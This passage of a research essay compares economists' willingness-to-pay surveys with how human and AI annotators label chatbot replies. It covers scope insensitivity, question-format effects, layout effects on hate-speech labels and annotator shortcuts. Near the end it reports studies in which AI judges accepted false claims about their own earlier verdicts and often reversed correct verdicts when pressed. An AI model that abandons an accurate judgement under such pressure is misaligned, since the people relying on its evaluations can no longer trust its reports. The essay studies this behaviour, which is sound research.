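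Using separate groups matters because someone who prices 2,000 birds and then 200,000 can see that the second answer should be higher, and may raise it just to be consistent. Kahneman had argued in the 1980s that researchers missed the problem because they put both questions to the same people. But Boyle, who worked on the bird study with Desvousges and colleagues, argued in a 2010 foreword that separate groups face a harder test than shoppers do, since shoppers see the alternatives together. He cited a study in which choice experiments, which show several levels of a good side by side, found more sensitivity than contingent valuation did.

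Annotators see two replies to the same request side by side, which should help them notice which is better. But they rarely see an improvement to a medical answer next to an improvement to a poem, so they have little to help them judge which improvement is larger.

### The defence of surveys

Kahneman and his colleagues thought the amounts people offered reflected a feeling that hardly grows with the number of birds, but defenders of surveys blame the questionnaires. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) re-examines Kahneman's original example, in which people in Toronto supposedly offered only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small district. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%. Textbooks were repeating Kahneman's claim as fact, though nobody had published a statistical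 test of it.

Carson argued that most surveys are sensitive to scope. He found more than 30 tests with separate groups, although Diamond and Hausman had written that few existed apart from those by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman. Boyle wrote more cautiously in 2010 that it was still difficult to establish whether the values in a survey respond to scope.

People can also have a good reason to offer the same amount. Carson imagines a survey about buying a habitat that shelters five endangered species. One group hears that the purchase will protect all five, and another hears that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that the land will shelter the other three as well, and offer just as much. Similarly, an annotator who spots one invented court case in an AI's legal answer may stop trusting the whole answer, so four more invented cases would make little difference to the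 rating.

### How much sensitivity is enough

A survey can pass a scope test even if people's answers change too little with the size of the benefit. The usual test checks whether the difference between groups is too large to be chance, which depends partly on how many people took part. Suppose people offer an average of $30 for a partial clean-up of a river and $40 for a complete one, and individual offers have a standard deviation of $100. With 100 people in each group, the $10 difference is only 0.7 standard errors, and the survey fails. With 1,000 in each group, the same $10 difference is 2.2 standard errors, and the survey passes.

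The NOAA panel had warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage, without saying how much would be adequate. The adding-up test sets a specific standard. In the river example, researchers would tell a third group that the government had already committed to the partial clean-up, and ask what they would pay to have the rest done. The answer should be about $10, the difference between the $40 for the full clean-up and the $30 for the partial one. If it is $25, the two parts add up to $55 rather than $40, so the survey fails the adding-up test even though it passed the scope test.

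But a survey might fail the adding-up test because the test is too demanding. Bishop and Boyle (2021) point out in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies* that it relies on assumptions about preferences that a scope test doesn't need, and that researchers must resolve practical problems before they can use it routinely. Similarly, Carson argues that economic theory predicts which group should offer more, but not how much more, unless researchers add strong assumptions that probably don't hold for public goods.

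The dispute has continued for more than a decade. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the studies with scope tests and found only three that made it possible to judge whether the response was large enough. They focused on a 2009 survey that had found a statistically significant effect, and argued that the effect was too small. The researchers who ran the survey replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the critics had misinterpreted their study and that the criticism was therefore invalid. In his 2024 paper, Whitehead accepted that he had made one mistake in criticising an adding-up test by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, but said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged.

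The defenders make a good case that insensitivity is avoidable, but their case that the amounts are the right size is weaker because most studies can't show whether they are.

### What a comparison leaves out

Pairwise preference data has a more basic problem, because annotators are usually asked only which reply is better, not how much better. A reply that wins by fixing a typo counts the same as one that wins by fixing a dangerous medical error. Anthropic did ask how much better the preferred reply was, but used only the choice of winner for training.

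Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three requests. Model A avoids a critical medical error on the first, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B is slightly better on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but the developer would much rather have model A.

No training method that uses only comparisons of which reply is better is guaranteed to find the model a developer most prefers. The proof considers two developers who agree about which reply is better for every request, but disagree about which requests matter. One cares most about medical answers and the other about style. Since they agree on every comparison, their datasets are identical, and any training method will give them both the same model. If the choice is between a model with better medical answers and one with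 better style, one developer will get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two datasets remain identical.

The theorem matters only when training has to do worse on some requests to do better on others. If one available model were better on every request, comparisons would be enough to find it. But when Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference training, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. The training had traded performance on some requests for performance on others without any information about which mattered more.

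In the proof, the better reply always wins, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses inconsistent choices to estimate how much better one reply is than another. Whitfill and Slocum respond that win rates are a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone might choose a reply without a spelling mistake, and just as many might choose one without dangerous medical advice, so the model would give the two improvements the same reward. Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, which isn't enough to show its win rate.

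Developers could get some of the missing information without asking for numbers, by asking annotators which of two improvements matters more when the improvements are in replies to different requests. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only comparisons between replies to the same request. This approach would resemble the NOAA panel's proposal to compare new oil spills with a few reference spills.

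### Asking annotators for amounts

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed the willingness-to-pay method. For more than 25,000 pairs of replies from Arena and the HH-RLHF dataset, five annotators said how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. The annotators reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a reply. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation so that someone who named large sums for everything would not dominate the results.

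Nobody paid anything, so the amounts are open to the same doubts as answers to any other hypothetical valuation question. The rescaling would remove any uniform exaggeration, but not exaggeration that was larger for some kinds of improvement than for others.

The researchers give two examples to check that the amounts make sense. An annotator put a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, on getting a proper answer about data structures rather than a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. A more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a chatty one. These examples are reassuring, but a scope test would need many pairs in which the researchers controlled the size of the improvement.

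They also trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then measured how well each predicted amounts for new pairs. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. The amounts must therefore follow some pattern, since a model couldn't learn to predict pure noise. But a model trained on amounts has an advantage at predicting amounts, and it would have had one even if the annotators had consistently paid more for longer responses.

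A fairer test used pairs of very simple models that differed on only three requests. Annotators chose between the replies to each request, named an amount for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices picked it in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those the amounts led to a model the annotator liked at least as well as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for choices. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some annotators liked both models equally.)

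This is in effect a lenient adding-up test, because the amounts for separate requests had to combine into the right overall choice. It is the best evidence that the amounts contain useful information. It also suggests that in simple cases the strength of a preference doesn't often change the result, since the two methods agreed 88% of the time. However, the annotators had just named the amounts, and some may have chosen a model to match what they had named.

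The benefits were smaller when the researchers trained a real chatbot, a version of the small open model Mistral-7B. "Choices" and "amounts" in the table refer to the labels used in training. Except in the last row, the figures show how often each chatbot favoured the reply that annotators had preferred.

| Measure | Choices | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
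| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the benchmark Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the chatbot trained on amounts did slightly better on important pairs and worse on style. But the weighting by stated amounts again favours the model trained on them. Most of the other differences are two or three percentage points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. In a simulation where an AI reward model supplied the exact size of every difference, training on amounts raised the average reward by 50% more than training on choices. Human annotators can't supply sizes that accurate, so this result shows what the method could achieve with perfect answers.

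### Whether voters respond to accuracy

Asking for amounts helps only if people can tell how much better one reply is. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) provide evidence on this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using about 128,000 English-language Arena votes. They fitted a random utility model in which a reply's appeal depends on its accuracy, its style and the model that wrote it. An AI model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every reply from 0 to 10.

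The table shows their estimates of L, the utility a reply loses because of its errors, for an average user and an average request. The win rates come from the usual random utility formula and exclude votes that rejected both replies.

| Accuracy score of the other reply | L | Win rate of a reply scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

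Voters respond to the size of the difference, but mostly when a reply is very bad. The loss L rises by 0.29 when accuracy falls from 10 to 7, and by about 1 when it falls from 7 to 3. The model requires L to rise as accuracy falls, so its results could not have shown that people like errors, but it does not require the rise to be so small near the top of the scale and so large near the bottom.

Length influences voters about as much as moderate inaccuracy does. When two replies are otherwise equal, one that is a standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, the longer reply is roughly three times the length of the other. A drop in accuracy score from 10 to 7 is also one standard deviation, so in that sense the two changes are the same size, and voters respond slightly more to length.

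Under the scoring instructions, a reply scored 7 may contain a minor error or an unsupported claim. Some voters may see the flaw and reasonably not mind. Others may miss it, as many non-experts did when Findeis and colleagues planted errors in long factual answers. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, but both produce a win rate close to 50%.

Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, but that figure depends heavily on how they assume the weight varies across users. A model that allows users to dislike accuracy fits the data equally well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate replies. A version with three types of user fits better still, with 35% of users giving accuracy almost no weight and 17% giving it more than five times the average weight. Because the model treats every vote as if it came from a different person,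 it can't show whether some people never care about accuracy or many people ignore it some of the time.

Mistakes in the AI model's scores could make voters look less sensitive than they are. When a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample, the two models agreed 81% of the time on whether a reply's accuracy was low, medium or high. But 7 and 10 both count as high, so this is little evidence of how reliably the scores separate a 7 from a 10. The models agreed only 58% of the time on which reply in a pair scored higher or whether the two tied.

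Scoring errors could hide a moderate preference for accuracy, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong one. If a third of the replies scored 7 were really as accurate as those scored 10, voters would choose between them at random. Replies scored 10 would then have to beat the other replies scored 7 roughly 61% of the time to produce the observed 57%. If half were that accurate, the figure would be roughly 64%. Errors among the replies scored 10 would push it higher.

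### Ratings of severity

Ratings on a scale can record how large a difference is, but people don't always use them that way. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants viewed sequences of ten images from railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had marked the people it detected. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 after each of 48 sequences.

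| Images in which the AI missed someone | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9 |
| 3 | 55.5 |
| 4 to 9 | 56.1 |
| All 10 | 57.8 |

Participants gave no lower a rating for missing someone throughout the sequence than for missing someone in three images. Two further experiments, each with 33 new participants, showed the same plateau. Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their ratings for the separate images, so a few bad images seem to have counted for more than the rest.

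The seriousness of a failure depends not only on the number of images but also on how much danger the missed people are in, and participants responded strongly to danger. When the AI missed people who were hard to see, its average rating was 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. *When more precision is worse* (2026), a later study in the same railway setting, notes that distance to the tracks has repeatedly had the strongest effect on such ratings. Participants considered danger even though they had been told that the AI could not assess it and only had to detect people. A developer who used these ratings to improve detection would be training the AI partly on a different task, assessing danger.

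Müller did not independently vary how many people the AI missed, and scenes with large crowds often showed people in danger. The sequences with three missed images also showed different events from those with ten. These differences could hide some sensitivity to how long the AI kept missing people, but they are unlikely to explain why the plateau appeared for both obvious and hard-to-see misses.

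The ratings in *PluriHarms* followed severity more closely. The researchers had an AI model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150. A hundred people then rated all 150 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example at one end and a request for help with trafficking children at the other. The average rating of a request had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the harm level the AI model had been told to aim for.

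This counts against the idea that people can't judge size. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, which are hard to rank, and this may have lowered the correlation. The examples at each end of the scale may have raised it by giving everyone the same idea of what 0 and 100 meant. But the average of a hundred ratings hides much of the variation between people, and a developer who collects one rating per request has only individual ratings. In a separate analysis of individual ratings, the intended harm level and dozens of other features of the requests together explained only 27% of the variation.

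## Does the form of the question change the labels and the model?

An annotator can rate replies, choose between two of them, or say how much they would pay for the better one. If people have settled preferences, all three answers should favor the same reply. Economists tested this by asking people to value the same good in different formats, and often got different values. AI researchers have since found similar effects in labels, and have shown that some of them carry over to models trained on those labels.

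### One wetland, three values

The Norfolk Broads, a wetland in eastern England, depend on ageing flood defences to keep out the North Sea. Bateman, Langford and colleagues (1995), in *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, describe interviews with nearly 2,900 people there, mostly visitors, about how much extra tax they would pay in a year to prevent flooding. One group named the most they would pay. The other group said yes or no to a randomly chosen price between £1 and £500, then went through a bidding game in which the interviewer doubled the price after a yes, halved it after a no, and after three prices asked for the person's maximum.

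| Format | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Name an amount | £67 |
| Yes or no to one price | £140 |
| Final amount in the bidding game | £75 |

The £140 and the £75 come from the same people, only a few questions apart. The £140 is less certain because it depends on the curve the researchers fitted to the answers. A simpler version of the curve gives £144, with a margin of error from £75 to £261. But the difference also appears in the raw answers, where more people said yes to a typical price than volunteered that much when they had to name an amount.

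The first price in the bidding game also affected people's final amounts. In the formula that best fitted those amounts, doubling the first price raised the final amount by about 30%. Someone who started at £100 would therefore end with an amount about 2.4 times that of a similar person who started at £10. People who knew their maximum would have given the same final amount whatever the first price was.

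A payment card has no starting price, but the sums printed on it may influence people too. *Willingness to pay for colorectal cancer screening*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, found signs of this. In its studies, yes-or-no questions gave the highest values, followed by the bidding game, and both open questions and payment cards gave lower values. In *Comparing willingness-to-pay*, Frew, Wolstenholme and Whynes report that a bidding game with 106 people produced considerably higher values than open questions or cards had.

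If a question format raised every value by the same proportion, a developer who needs only a ranking could ignore the effect. But changing the format can also reverse the ranking. Slovic's gamblers, for example, chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

### Incentives or suggestion

Economists expect a single vote and a request to name an amount to produce different values. A single vote gives people a reason to answer honestly, but people who name an amount may understate it in the hope that others will pay, or may just guess their share of the cost. Psychologists offer another explanation, that people who are unsure what the good is worth take the stated price as a hint.

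Bateman and colleagues could not separate these explanations. About 4% of the people asked to name an amount refused to pay because they thought someone else should. A few others named amounts up to five times their yearly spending on recreation and the environment, perhaps to push up the average. Leaving out the highest 5% of answers cuts the average from £67 to £47.

Vossler and Zawojska (2020), in *Behavioral Drivers or Economic Incentives?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which every question format gave people the same incentive to be honest. Single votes, votes with a follow-up, payment cards and open questions produced statistically indistinguishable values. Andor, Frondel and Horvath (2020) found higher values from open questions than from votes, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the gap was much smaller among people who believed the survey could affect policy. Both results suggest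 that incentives explain much of the difference between formats, which supports the defenders of surveys.

Choice experiments and contingent valuation also give different values in some studies. Lloyd-Smith, Zawojska and Adamowicz (2018), in *Moving beyond the contingent valuation versus choice experiment debate*, cite 11 comparisons in which choice experiments gave higher values, one in which they gave lower values, and 12 in which the two methods gave similar values. It is hard to say why the values differ, because the surveys usually differed in several ways at once, such as the number of options and the number of questions.

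They then tested layout alone, presenting the same options as text to some people and as a table to others. They told participants how much money each outcome was worth to them, so every question had a right answer. Overall, people did equally well with both layouts, although their results differed on the first question. Layout may matter little when people know what they want and have had some practice, but annotators usually have to work out for themselves what a reply is worth.

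Annotators also have no tax bill to avoid, because their answers don't lead to one. If the question's format still changes their labels, the economists' explanation can't be the reason, but annotators might be trying to finish quickly.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern and colleagues had 917 American crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

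The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an early language model. The accuracy figures below come from new tweets labelled in all five layouts. Each figure is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that people had flagged and its accuracy on tweets they had not, so guessing would score 50%.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
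|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

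Depending on the layout, annotators labelled between 26.8% and 33.5% of the same tweets as hate speech, a relative difference of a quarter. They flagged the fewest tweets in each category when both questions were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both categories together may also have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

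Some annotators went through all their tweets once for each label. They used the second label less often than people who had started with it. Annotators labelled 54.4% of tweets offensive when that label came second, compared with 59.0% when it came first. For hate speech, the figures were 31.8% and 33.5%. Tiredness or boredom could explain this, but the researchers did not test for either.

The models' predictions differed too. On a kappa-like scale, the model trained on one-screen labels for offensive language agreed with the other four models at 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Accuracy differed less, by at most about three percentage points.

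The models did not do best on new labels from the layout they were trained on, as would be expected if they had learned its habits. Labels from some layouts were harder for the models in general to predict. For example, models predicted offensive language less accurately when the test labels came from an annotator's second pass than from a first pass. The layouts may therefore have changed how carefully people worked, or how readily they flagged a tweet, more than their idea of what counts as hateful. A developer who tests a model on labels from only one layout could blame the model for a low score caused by poor labels.

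### Rating replies and comparing them

Judging a chatbot's replies is a different task from labelling tweets, and developers mostly use comparisons for it. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating replies one at a time would favour the same replies as comparing them. People rated replies from Alpaca, a small early chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 7. In a separate task, people saw two replies together and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers treated the higher-rated reply in each pair as the winner and compared the results with people's direct choices. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator.

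| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues stress that ratings and choices disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. They also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three other people, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between people's ratings and choices was 63.1%. The comparison is rough, because a majority choice is steadier than one person's answer, but it suggests that changing the format added little to the usual disagreement between annotators.

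GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the choices, so disagreement between people can't explain its results. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same reply only 62% of the time. Random variation in the model's answers could explain some of the mismatch.

The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies to new requests. People judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies side by side, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the choice-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people rated the replies separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The advantage of training on choices disappeared, but the 0.7-point gap is too small to show that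 training on ratings was better.

One explanation is that people notice different things in each format. In one of the study's examples, people who compared two replies preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull. Those who rated the replies separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, argues that comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. It also notes that separate scores can miss subtle differences and depend on how each rater uses the scale.

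### Ties, time and outside help

Adding a tie button can change what a reward model learns even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 45 annotators out of 100 prefer reply A, 15 prefer reply B and 40 have no preference. Without a tie button, the 40 might split evenly, giving A 65% of the votes and a reward gap of 0.62. With a tie button, the developer might discard the ties before training, as Bansal and colleagues did. That would give A 75% of the remaining votes and a reward gap of 1.10.

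A scale with more points lets researchers decide later which answers to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, set aside the "slightly better" answers.

Allowing neutral answers can also change a study's conclusion. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in specific dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one value every time, its abstract and dilemma rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas as well brought the correlation to zero or below for many models, because they chose between the values too rarely to produce a stable ranking.

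Formats also take different amounts of time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts rated paintings individually and then compared them in pairs. The ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons took 108. A single comparison took roughly as long as a rating, but a collection contains far more possible pairs than paintings. For example, 100 paintings form 4,950 pairs.

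The information annotators can consult may matter more than the format of their answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and a description of what a good response needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also consult search engines and AI models, it was 3.2 points. Differences between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the guidelines is uncertain, but the benefit of the outside tools is much clearer.

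### Whether AI judges escape the problem

AI judges can repeat a task thousands of times without getting bored. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven AI models. They used 12 versions of the task, which varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to report its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each version.

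| What the researchers compared | Typical agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Same model, same version, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different version | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

Random variation can't easily explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because the researchers compared versions using each model's most common label from three runs. As with constructed preferences, repeating the same task would not have revealed the problem.

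The labels also depended on the model. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Across all combinations of model and version, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Giving the models six tweets at a time increased hate speech labels for three models and reduced them for four, so a developer can't correct for this with the same adjustment for every model.

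AI annotators seem more sensitive to the task's design than people are. Reiter and colleagues compared the human labels from Kern's five layouts with the AI labels from the six versions that did not ask for confidence. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much for the AI models as for people, and the share labelled hate speech 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the people and the models did not work with identical layouts. Asking both questions together reduced people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 percentage points but increased the AI models' by 2.7 points. So testing instructions on people is a poor way to predict how an AI judge will respond to them.

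Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. The request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points, and the models reported less confidence when the same tweets came in groups of six. These results may not hold for every model, since the study did not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and some of those it tested were already old.

To test questions with a false premise, Wu adapted the experiment with swapped choices for AI judges. Each of 15 models chose between the replies in 200 pairs and explained its choices. A follow-up message then calmly stated that the model had preferred the other reply and asked why. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

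Most of the judges therefore did better than the human annotators, but they had an easier task. The conversation still contained their original choice and both replies, whereas the annotators had to rely on memory. When Wu had the judges give only their choice, without an explanation, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some judges seem to have relied on their written explanations to identify which reply they had chosen.

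Many models also gave in when the follow-up message described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it. The median rate across 13 models was 91.4%. An ordinary judging task doesn't include such pressure, but a developer who questions a judge about its verdict could easily change the verdict by accident.

### Whether any format is the right one

Vossler and Zawojska's experiment suggests that people can have a value for a good that several question formats will recover if the incentives are right. It is less clear that a tweet has a true label. Kern and colleagues point out that if it does, the effects of layout are errors. If labels from different layouts are equally valid, researchers who choose a layout partly choose what the model will learn. None of the five layouts was clearly best, so Kern and colleagues suggest using several.

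The most useful format depends on what the developer has to decide. Comparisons show which of two responses people prefer, while separate ratings can show that both fail. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses both formats. Annotators first score each response on minimum standards such as safety and factual support, then compare responses for overall quality. The amounts Whitfill and Slocum collected also indicate how much an improvement matters.

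Ratings and comparisons can disagree even when they measure the same thing, because people don't always answer consistently. Researchers could check by having the same people rate and compare the same replies twice. If people's ratings matched their own earlier ratings much better than they matched their choices, the format would be having a consistent effect. If the ratings matched both about equally well, most of the difference would be noise.

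Reiter and colleagues' AI annotators agreed with themselves much more when the task stayed the same than when it changed, so the form of the task had a consistent effect on their labels. The evidence on people is less direct, but Bansal and colleagues' figures look more like ordinary disagreement. Even a consistent effect may have no useful meaning. For example, if a model labels fewer tweets offensive when it reads six at once, it is probably not detecting a different kind of offensiveness.

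## Which shortcuts do respondents and annotators take?

When Kern and colleagues put two questions on one screen, some annotators may have ticked a single box and moved on. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means accepting the first answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The mild form is a shortcut, in which people think about the question but use only part of the information. The extreme form is carelessness, in which they enter anything that looks like an answer without thinking about the question.

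Researchers' methods for checking responses are good at catching carelessness but much worse at catching shortcuts. YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* uses signs such as racing through a survey, choosing the same option many times in a row, and failing attention checks, which are questions that anyone who is reading will get right. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments because of failed checks, unfinished pairs or other odd behaviour. But an annotator comparing pairs of explanations of a rental contract could skim them, always pick the longer one, and still take a normal amount of time and pass every check.

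| Shortcut | In a survey | In annotation | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Taking the first option that seems reasonable | Judging a reply by its opening lines | Record how long people spend and what they read |
| Yea-saying | Agreeing to a price to show support for the cause | Clicking "helpful" to be agreeable | Reverse the question or change its format |
| Choosing by position | Picking whatever is at the top of a list | Picking the reply on the left | Randomise the order |
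| Ignoring attributes | Choosing a train without looking at the fare | Choosing a reply without checking its facts | Ask people, or infer it from many choices |

Economists have suspected yea-saying because people often state higher values in surveys than they show in experiments or real markets. *Yea-Saying in Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Blamey, Bennett and Morrison, 1999) proposed a new question format to reduce it and compared that format with the usual yes-or-no question. Along with incentives, yea-saying may help explain why people at the Norfolk Broads said yes to higher prices than they volunteered. Asking annotators to choose between two replies largely avoids this problem, because neither answer is a "yes", but they can still go along with whichever reply sounds more confident.

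### Commuters who seemed to ignore the fare

Economists can ask people which attributes they ignored in a choice experiment, or infer this from their choices. To infer it, they usually fit a model with two classes of people, one of which gives the attribute zero weight, and estimate the share of people in each. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 articles in which an average of 30% of respondents ignored the cost, ranging from 0% to 78% across studies.

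Willingness to pay is especially hard to estimate when respondents ignore cost, because the calculation divides by the weight a person puts on price, and a weight of zero implies that they would pay any amount. When Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, they put 24% of respondents in a class that ignored everything. Willingness to pay among the rest was 15–20% lower than the original model's estimate.

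But a low weight can look like a weight of zero. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, studied 368 British rail and bus commuters who each chose among three trips ten times. The usual model, which assumes that one group gives the fare zero weight, implied that 44% of the commuters belonged to that group. When the researchers let the model estimate the group's weight instead, it fitted much better and implied that the group did care about the fare, though only about a fourteenth as much as everyone else.

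In a third model, one class still ignored the attribute, but people in the other class could care about it to any degree.

| Attribute | Share ignoring it, usual model | Share ignoring it when weights can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| How often delays happen | 74% | 0% |
| Average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| Free text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |

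The new figures are more believable, since it would be odd if four commuters in five ignored having to stand. Like the estimate that 16% of Arena users ignore accuracy, they still depend on an assumption about how weights vary. Hess and colleagues chose a curve that allows for many people with weights close to zero, so they may have counted some people who ignored the fare as caring very little about it. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the share ignoring the fare fell from 39% but was still 16%. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* also attributes inflated rates to the usual models.

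Researchers can't tell why someone ignored the fare from a weight of zero, even if the weight really is zero. A commuter whose employer pays for the ticket has no reason to look at the fare, so ignoring it reflects what they want. Another commuter may care about the fare but find six attributes too many to compare. Researchers could tell the two apart by describing the trips with fewer attributes. The weight on fare should then rise for the overloaded commuter and stay at zero for the one whose employer pays.

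### Confident replies and missed errors

*Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides early evidence of similar shortcuts in AI feedback. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of replies, and another marked whether each reply contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

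Part of that gap may come from the measurements. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and the noise from such disagreement makes links look weaker than they are. People also can't lower a rating for an error they don't notice, even if they care about errors.

A second experiment tested this more directly by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the reply was assertive. They thought uncertain replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertive replies also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though good replies may simply have sounded more assertive.

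These crowdworkers were paying attention. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included a reply that a model had written to a different request, and the crowdworkers rated it lower than the other reply more than 97% of the time. But they also rated it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed an overall impression and based their more specific ratings on it. Removing everyone who failed the check would have excluded few of them.

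The models in the study are old, but the non-experts in Findeis and colleagues' 2025 experiment often missed factual errors too.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM data to look for signs of what people reward. PRISM participants had said in a survey how important qualities such as being factual, safe or creative were to them. The analysis covers 1,396 people, who rated 29,347 replies from 1 to 100 after up to four models had answered the same opening request.

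The researchers measured 12 features of each reply's text. They designed seven to match qualities in the survey. For example, they counted numerals and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative a reply was. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, formatting and refusal language. They then compared replies to the same request, allowing for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen.

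| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | +3.7 |
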